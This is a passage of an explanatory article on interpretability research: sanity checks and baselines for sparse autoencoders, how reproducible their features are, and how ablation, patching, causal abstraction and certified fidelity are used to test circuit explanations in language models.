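A probe needs labels, so it can find only properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs none. It takes an activation x and produces a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, from which it rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = f(W^{\mathrm{enc}}x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\mathrm{dec}}z + b^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder, $W^{\mathrm{enc}}$, determines which features are active. The function f sets many of the values to zero, for instance all the negative ones. Each column of the decoder, $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding number in z is the amount of that direction to add. In its standard form, training minimises

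$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. They then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and try to name what those texts share.

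An SAE's loss doesn't depend on anything the network does after producing x. The directions that allow a sparse reconstruction are therefore not guaranteed to be the ones the network computes with, though that is the hope. The SAE can reduce its loss by using any regularity in the activations, including one that comes straight from the text. If "serendipitous" is a rare word with a distinctive vector, a feature for that word will help with reconstruction whether or not a later layer uses it.

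Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an SAE's apparent success requires a trained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. A language model described each feature from example texts, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when the team gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, which suggests that consistent token vectors are enough to produce features that people can describe.

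Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, however deep the layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average score did not reflect this difference, because a single-token description such as "the word *serendipitous*" is easy to write and check. The scores also overlapped less in small models, where random networks scored relatively poorly, and Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that scores of a similar kind separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

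SAE researchers seem to have accepted the result as valid but attributed it partly to the automated pipeline that wrote and scored the descriptions. This is based on a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, which summarised replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others. The single-token features are consistent with the pipeline being partly responsible, and Heap and colleagues themselves recommend better measures of how abstract a feature is.

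### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Heap and colleagues randomised the network, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE.

They began with artificial activations so that they would know the true directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them in varying amounts to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, numbers that researchers don't know for a real model. In the more realistic version of the test, where some directions appeared far more often than others, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43 per cent.

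These figures are compatible because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common directions. At the frequencies the team used, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for roughly 55 per cent of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rest. Unequal frequencies don't fully explain the missed directions, though. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK found just 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

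No one knows the true features of a real language model, so in the second experiment the team compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random baselines. They trained most of these on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

- In the **frozen decoder** baseline, every feature's direction stays at its random starting value. The encoder can still learn when to activate each feature.
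- In the **frozen encoder** baseline, the encoder's weights stay random. Training can adjust the threshold at which each feature becomes active, and the decoder can learn what to do with it.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder** baseline, the encoder trains normally and the directions can move, but only while their cosine similarity to their starting values is at least 0.8. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction that has gone further.

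The team compared them on three benchmarks besides reconstruction. The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicts, from a description of a feature, which texts activate it. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies them. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

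The baselines came close to the fully trained SAEs on all three, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These comparisons use the best baseline for each benchmark, however, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The fuller results for BatchTopK, averaged over three training runs, are less even:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
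|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The sparse probing result seems the most damaging, because a frozen decoder keeps most of the trained SAE's advantage over random guessing, which would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that match any given concept by chance. The frozen decoder's causal editing score is less impressive than it looks, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. That benchmark takes the average of two rates, how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

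The soft-frozen decoder did best at causal editing, but it is also the least random of the three. A limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of falling within the limit of a given true feature, but a direction could still learn a good deal about a feature without matching it closely. A tighter limit of 0.95 leaves less room for this, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, so partial learning may not explain the whole result.

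"Match" also slightly overstates how close these scores are. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training evidently improves an SAE, but often by so little on these benchmarks that a good score reported without a baseline is weak evidence that the SAE has found meaningful features.

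In February 2026, the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggested that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version concludes that existing benchmarks cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and presents the findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. The evidence supports the revised wording better. An SAE might still be useful for a particular job, such as helping auditors find an objective that someone has hidden in a model.

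Korznikov and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train all three baselines on the same data, compare the new SAE with them on every benchmark used to support the claim, and repeat the training with several random seeds where possible. Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the extra work is modest for a model of this size.

### Whether two SAEs find the same features

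If an SAE finds the features that a network uses, then a second SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* while studying how much data SAEs need. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was usually very close to the reference. Sparse probing results changed little even with 5 million, and on several other benchmarks the SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better.

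The team then paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2 per cent of features were shared at 5 million tokens, 16.9 per cent at 25 million and 28.9 per cent at 50 million. An older design, which penalises feature activations, reached 28.4, 41.1 and 47.3 per cent at the same token counts.

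More features count as matched under a looser standard that ignores how similar the paired features are. By that standard, the encoder and decoder of the BatchTopK SAE gave the same counterpart for 66.6 per cent of features at 5 million tokens. But the paired features can have quite different meanings. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

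Some of the mismatch may come from the SAEs' random starting points rather than the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Comparing two reference SAEs, each trained on 500 million tokens but from different starting points, would show the most agreement one could expect.

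Features that differ between SAEs can still describe the same information. Two people could describe the same positions on a map using axes that point in different directions, and none of their coordinates would match. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), also cited by Ghosh's team, found that the features that changed with the random seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they clustered in small subspaces that did recur from one SAE to another. A claim about such a subspace may therefore hold across SAEs even when a claim about one feature in it does not. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat individual features as scientific objects.

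## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal state

A network might not use a feature even if every SAE trained on the network finds it. Testing whether the network uses the feature requires changing the network's internal state, and the replacement value researchers choose affects the result, sometimes as much as the part they set out to test.

### Removing and restoring activations

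Many of these experiments use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers usually study GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and score it by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Researchers who ablate part of a network can choose from several replacements for its normal output.

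- **Zero ablation** uses zeros. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, zero is an arbitrary value, and there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the network.
- **Mean ablation** uses the part's average output over a set of prompts. For IOI these are usually prompts that mention three different people, so that no name is the right answer.
- **Resample ablation** uses the part's output on one other prompt.

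Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they remove the information about which name should come next but keep the information that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a researcher is studying.

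Resampling can also add misleading information. Miller and colleagues looked at a model that had to name an athlete's sport from three options. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33 per cent, the same as guessing. When they resampled instead, accuracy fell to 0, because the replacement activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

Activation patching copies activations between runs too, often to restore an answer rather than destroy it.

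1. Run the network on a clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as one where Mary buys the flowers.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the last step as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

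where g is the behaviour score, here the logit difference. If it is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.8 after patching, the recovery is 4.8/6, or 0.8.

Removing a part of a model and restoring it can lead to different conclusions about whether that part matters. If either of two heads can produce the answer "Mary" on its own, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one after both are removed brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, removing one is enough to lose the answer, and restoring only one after both are removed doesn't recover it.

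Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore used both tests to select attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 copies of the symbols B and C in varying proportions, and measured how the proportion shifted the model's preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91 per cent of the effect, and patching that head scored 0.97 out of 1 for reproducing it. When all the Cs came first, ablating 12 heads, the most the search allowed, removed only 66 per cent of the effect, and patching them scored 0.76.

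Some of these heads also matter for ordinary language. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbols, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets of heads from the same layers. They caution that high recovery from patching doesn't show that the heads could do the task by themselves, because the rest of the model was intact.

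### How a circuit gets its score

Testing whether a circuit can do the task by itself requires ablating everything outside it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here m(M) is the whole model's average score on the task, m(C) is the average with everything outside circuit C mean-ablated, and m(∅) is the average with everything mean-ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the whole model, and 0 means it scores no better than the fully ablated model. A value above 1 means the circuit scores higher than the whole model, because the parts outside it normally suppress the behaviour.

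To measure completeness, researchers instead ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and apply the same formula. The best score is 0, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) specifies, because it means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses simple ratios of probabilities and reports a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2 for a circuit of 11 neurons. The word "eat" kept 95 per cent of its usual probability with the circuit alone and 20 per cent with the rest of the model alone.

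Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, show how much these scores depend on the ablation method. They re-tested two circuits that earlier researchers found by hand, one for IOI and one for predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Besides mean and resample ablation, they used optimal ablation, which learns constant replacement values that keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

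| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Python documentation, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |

The team that discovered the IOI circuit had reported 87 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable choices would have put the figure above 100 per cent or below 0. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gives a substantially higher figure than averaging first and then calculating the percentage.

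Knowing a model's true algorithm doesn't settle which ablation method is right. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled directly from a program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resample ablation preserves it, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Sometimes the choice of method makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give answers one higher than the true sum. Ablating a set of attention heads returned it to ordinary addition on every prompt, whichever of three replacement values the researchers used.

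A high average score can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. With mean ablation, the IOI circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that GPT-2 got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuit explained GPT-2's correct answers well but lacked most of what causes its errors. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention head and token position, the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

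### A readable circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21

Shi and colleagues' survey reports that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of just 0.21. The number comes from one case study of how Pythia-70M predicts the verb after a relative clause. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does" rather than "do". Marks and colleagues built the circuit from SAE features and had to label each one by hand. To keep the work manageable, they set a high threshold for including a node, which left 86 nodes.

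They used these nodes to describe two pathways. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs, and the other carries that information to the end of the relative clause. A faithfulness of 0.21 means the circuit recovers about a fifth of the difference in performance between a fully ablated model and the intact one. The pathways may well be real, but most of the model's performance depends on something else.

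The figure isn't typical of all their circuits. Across four agreement tasks, they report that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance. But those nodes include uninterpretable error terms, which stand for whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, faced the same trade-off when studying sentences that are easy to misread at first. They labelled two circuits by hand, with 155 and 65 features, and measured faithfulness of 0.20 and 3.48. Bringing faithfulness close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features. They say they cannot claim to have described the full mechanism, and they draw conclusions only about the most influential features.

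### Testing what each part does

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the role of each part of a circuit instead of the circuit as a whole. The researcher works out which internal changes should not affect the output if the explanation is true, and then makes them. Miller and colleagues give the example of an explanation in which part of the network only detects whether the input is even. If that is right, replacing the part's activation on 4 with its activation on 8 should not change the output. If the output does change, the part carries some other information that later layers use.

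Full causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the complete procedure is often impractical.

Causal abstraction also tests changes that should make a difference, and predicts what the difference will be. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models of the same process, one detailed and one simple. The algorithm is a faithful account if changing one of its variables has the same result as making the corresponding change inside the network. Asiaee writes this requirement as

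$$\tau\big(\mathrm{State}(M_L, x, \omega(i))\big) \approx \mathrm{State}(M_H, x, i)$$

where $M_L$ is the network, $M_H$ is the algorithm, x is the input and i is a change to the algorithm. The map ω translates that change into a change to the network's activations, and τ translates the resulting activations back into the algorithm's variables.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two, stores the partial sum at a particular location, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and saves the activation at that location, which should represent 9. They then run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the activation there with the saved one, which is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network will now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. An answer of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would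 suggest that the location already holds the complete sum.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis only weakly, because a rival hypothesis predicts the same answer. If the network instead started by adding the last two numbers, the location would hold 5 + 6 = 11, and the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12. Taking the saved activation from 4 + 5 + 7 would distinguish the two hypotheses, because the original still predicts 12 while the rival predicts 13.

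Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the network gives the predicted answer for 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 0.85. The score depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher chose, and even a perfect score doesn't rule out other algorithms that make the same predictions.

The partial sum may be spread across many neurons that also represent other things. Geiger and colleagues extend the definition to cover such variables, so a researcher can swap only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction and leave the rest unchanged.

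### Compensation

When researchers remove part of a network, later layers sometimes take over its function. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023. GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) contains "backup name movers", attention heads that copy the right name when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy it.

Suppose the usual head adds 4 to the logit difference and its backup adds nothing. After a researcher ablates the usual head, the backup adds 3. The ablation therefore lowers the logit difference by only 1, although the usual head was supplying all 4. A researcher who ablates one head at a time would underestimate the usual head and miss the backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by comparing a head's effect in the intact model with its effect after other heads are ablated.

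A small effect from an ablation can have more than one cause. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small and found features that respond to particular names in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, from an average of 3.73. With 15 ablated together, the model still answered 98 per cent of prompts correctly. Later layers may have compensated for the loss. Or the rest of the activation may also have contained the names, since the 15 features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the outputs of later heads change after the ablation, which compensation requires and a second copy of the information doesn't.

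### Dormant pathways

Compensation makes an important part look unimportant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that patching along a direction can make an unimportant part look important, which they called an "interpretability illusion".

An activation with two numbers can show how. The first number is 1 if the sentence is about John and −1 if it is about Mary, but no later layer uses it. The second number is always 0, although later layers would change the answer if it became 1. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for John and (−1, 0) for Mary. A researcher then patches the diagonal direction, which weights the two numbers equally, from the John run into the Mary run. The patch adds 1 to both numbers, producing (0, 1).

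The answer changes because the patch turns a difference in the number that stores the name into a change in the other number, which had been dormant. The researcher could wrongly conclude that this is the direction in which the network stores the name, but the network never uses the number that stores it. Copying the whole activation from the John run gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

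Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed methods for finding such directions, published a reply in 2024. They argued that Makelov's team had defined "illusion" too broadly, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition. They attributed the illusions the team found in practice to how it trained and evaluated its directions.

The reply is about what should count as an illusion and how often real experiments produce one. It doesn't rule out cases like the two-number example. Patching the whole activation as well is an easy check. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, a dormant pathway is a likely reason, although different parts of the activation could also have cancelled each other out.

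### States the network never enters by itself

The activation (0, 1) never occurs when that network runs normally. Researchers call such a state off-distribution, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network usually works. Mean ablation can also create such a state. If a value is always either 1 or −1, its average may be 0, which the network never produces. Resampling inserts a value that does occur on another prompt, but that value may never occur together with the current prompt's other values.

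Shi and colleagues describe how Cassano and colleagues tried to erase concepts from image generators by setting the matching SAE features to negative values. At a typical strength, between 45 and 100 per cent of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. A model judging the images found visible defects in 43 to 61 per cent of them, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for the unedited generators. In one system, Cassano's team then used the features only to detect the unwanted concept, and replaced the affected patches of the image's internal representation. The share of defective images fell from 57 to about 16 per cent. The features had located the concept well enough, and the damage came mainly from how the team had edited them.

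*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tests its circuits with mean ablation instead of full causal scrubbing, and argues that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This argument is a good defence of a faithfulness test, where the circuit has to keep working after researchers ablate everything else, but it helps less when the damage is the evidence. If ablating a head ruins the answer, the network may have needed the head, or the replacement value may have disrupted layers that never relied on the head. Researchers can make the second explanation less likely by using several replacement values and checking that ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads does less damage.

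### What "certified" fidelity guarantees

Each of these scores is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and researchers often check the estimate as runs come in. If they stop when it looks good, an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid. Asiaee proposes intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. At the 95 per cent level, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals, from the first run onwards, contain the true average.

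The simplest version extends the estimate after n runs by this much on either side:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

δ is the total chance of error, such as 0.05, and $\delta_n$ is the share assigned to run n. The shares add up to δ however long the experiment lasts. After 2,000 runs, $b_n$ is about 0.070. The comparable figure would be about 0.030 for a researcher who commits to 2,000 runs and checks the result only once. A more complex "betting" version of the interval becomes narrower when the scores vary little, and reached about 0.005 in Asiaee's GPT-2 experiments.

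The guarantee requires each score to lie between 0 and 1, clipped to that range if necessary. The inputs must be drawn independently from a stated distribution, and the interventions must also follow a stated distribution. A researcher may sample likely failures more often, but must decide how before seeing the next score and then reweight the results. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction.

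Asiaee applied the method to IOI circuits with 3 to 13 heads, patching the heads' activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones. Estimated recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version certified a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 runs, while the simplest version couldn't certify it in 2,000.

Another experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee compressed it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then tested whether the compressed network gave the same answers as the original when both received the same swaps. With a 10 per cent chance of swapping each unit, the best compressed network agreed with the original 99.0 per cent of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent. A certificate therefore means little unless it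 states the distribution of swaps used in the test.

It also can't show that the score measures the right thing, as Asiaee acknowledges. In the GPT-2 experiment, a circuit of only three heads had a recovery of 0.964, but the rest of the network was still running, so this doesn't mean that they can do the task alone. Recovery is also clipped, so a prompt on which the patch overshoots, with a recovery of 1.5, counts as a perfect 1. When Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit without clipping, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

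## What to do when several explanations pass the same tests

A test supports an explanation only if rival explanations would have failed it. For example, a single swap of activations couldn't establish the order in which a network adds three numbers, because two different orders predicted the same answer.

Statisticians describe a quantity as identifiable if the evidence, given enough of it, would narrow it down to a single value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to explanations. Once researchers have fixed which questions count, which explanations are admissible and how to score errors, the best explanations form the set

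$$\mathcal{E}^* = \arg\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} L(e)$$

where L(e) is the risk of explanation e. The task is identifiable if this set has one member. Researchers may agree in advance to ignore some differences, such as a rotation of the coordinates. Collecting more data makes each risk more precise, but it can't break a tie between explanations whose true risks are equal.

### Two sources of ambiguity

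Underspecification means that many models fit the same data. Suppose someone trains a linear probe on 50 labelled texts, representing each text by 2,000 activation values. Many different probes will classify all 50 texts correctly, but their classifications of new texts will differ. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be.

A network's behaviour is overdetermined when the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce it. An experiment can find one of these pathways and miss the others. The remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

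The remedy for underspecification can make overdetermination worse, so it matters which problem a researcher has. Preferring small, simple explanations is sensible when choosing among probes, but in a network with two working pathways it favors an explanation that leaves one of them out.

### Two pathways that copy the same input

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X.

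The four candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, both nodes, and neither. The standard faithfulness test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and compares the outputs. With B at 0, the output equals A, which equals X, so A alone passes. B alone passes for the same reason. Both together also pass, and only the empty circuit fails.

Choosing the smallest circuit that passes the tests rules out the circuit containing both A and B, even though it is the only complete account of the network. The circuits containing only A or only B remain tied, and simplicity can't break the tie because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged.

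Interventions on single nodes resolve the tie. A circuit predicts that changing a node outside it will have no effect.

| Intervention | Network's output | A alone predicts | B alone predicts | Both predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

If the five rows count equally and X is 1 half the time, A alone and B alone each have a risk of 0.2, while the pair has a risk of 0. Knocking out A refutes the claim that A alone produces the output, because the output stays the same. The faithfulness test misses this because it only disables nodes outside the circuit.

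The interventions to add are obvious in this example. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which parts duplicate each other, and some may do so only on certain inputs. *The Dead Salmons* leaves how to find the right interventions in large networks as an open problem.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it for explanations in the two ways researchers usually search larger models.

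The first search began with circuits. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on all the validation data with every other neuron and connection removed. The team then tried to interpret each circuit by finding a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with each neuron's activations. The 85 circuits that passed had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

In the second search, the team started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then looked for neurons that could act as each gate. A match needed perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, meaning that swapping activations always affected the output as the algorithm predicted. The team found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total, within the same network.

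A circuit from another XOR network in the paper has 24 valid interpretations. In twelve, one first-layer neuron computes "not both inputs are 1" and its neighbour computes "neither input is 1". In the other twelve, the two neurons swap roles. Both readings fit because each neuron's activation has three levels. It is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff. Placing it below the middle level gives "not both", and placing it above gives "neither".

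Part of the ambiguity comes from treating neurons as two-valued gates, when "this neuron tracks how many inputs are 1" would describe the activations better. Some of the competing explanations are also more alike than their number suggests. Two algorithms that passed the tests in the same network can use the same neurons and differ only in which of a neuron's values counts as "true". But the ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because two different neurons could fill the same role in either algorithm.

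Choosing the sparsest circuit can still leave several explanations, because the neurons in a single circuit can be interpreted in different ways without changing its sparsity. The circuit with 24 interpretations was among the twelve sparsest in its network. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories, usually because they expect it to predict better, but here every candidate already predicts the tested behaviour perfectly.

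The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where a search found nothing. The circuit figures are also underestimates, because the team had to skip the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one algorithm match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

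Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. A network with more tasks may have less spare capacity for duplicate pathways. This gives some hope for language models, which learn a vast number of tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

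### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

Because networks can spread a variable across many neurons, researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They reserve some of these coordinates for a variable in the proposed algorithm, swap only those between two runs, and convert the result back into an ordinary activation before the network finishes. They train the map so that the network's answers after the swap match the algorithm's predictions. Most researchers use linear maps, which in this method can only rotate or reflect the coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

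Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
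- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the network give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends on how much the map can do by itself. The second condition ensures that an activation still identifies the input that produced it, so the map can assign it whatever values the algorithm would have computed for that input. Swapping coordinates then creates combinations that no input produces. The map can convert each of these into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The map itself in effect contains the algorithm, so the match reveals almost nothing about the steps the network takes.

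Philosophers have faced a similar problem with physical objects. If carrying out a computation only requires some way of pairing an object's states with a program's states, then even a rock carries out any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts how such "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that they needed stricter criteria, and proposes causal abstraction as a way to define precisely when an object carries out a computation. The theorem suggests that causal abstraction needs a further restriction on the map to avoid becoming trivial too.

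A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. In one set of experiments, the task was indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks a name accordingly. Using a non-linear map, they fitted this algorithm to randomly initialised Pythia models of all four sizes tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of essentially 100 per cent. They could also fit it, less accurately, to fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

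The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because a random network fails its fifth condition. They are an experimental finding, and in one respect they are more worrying than the theorem, because the maps succeeded on sentences outside their training data.

In practice, a flexible map can fit many wrong algorithms but not every one. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one proposed algorithm stores the first input and does everything else in a single step. The non-linear map failed to fit this algorithm, scoring about 50 per cent. When the team trained it on just 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on those examples, but with 1.28 million it couldn't exceed 55 per cent even on its training data. The map probably lacked the capacity to memorise so many examples.

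### What each remedy achieves

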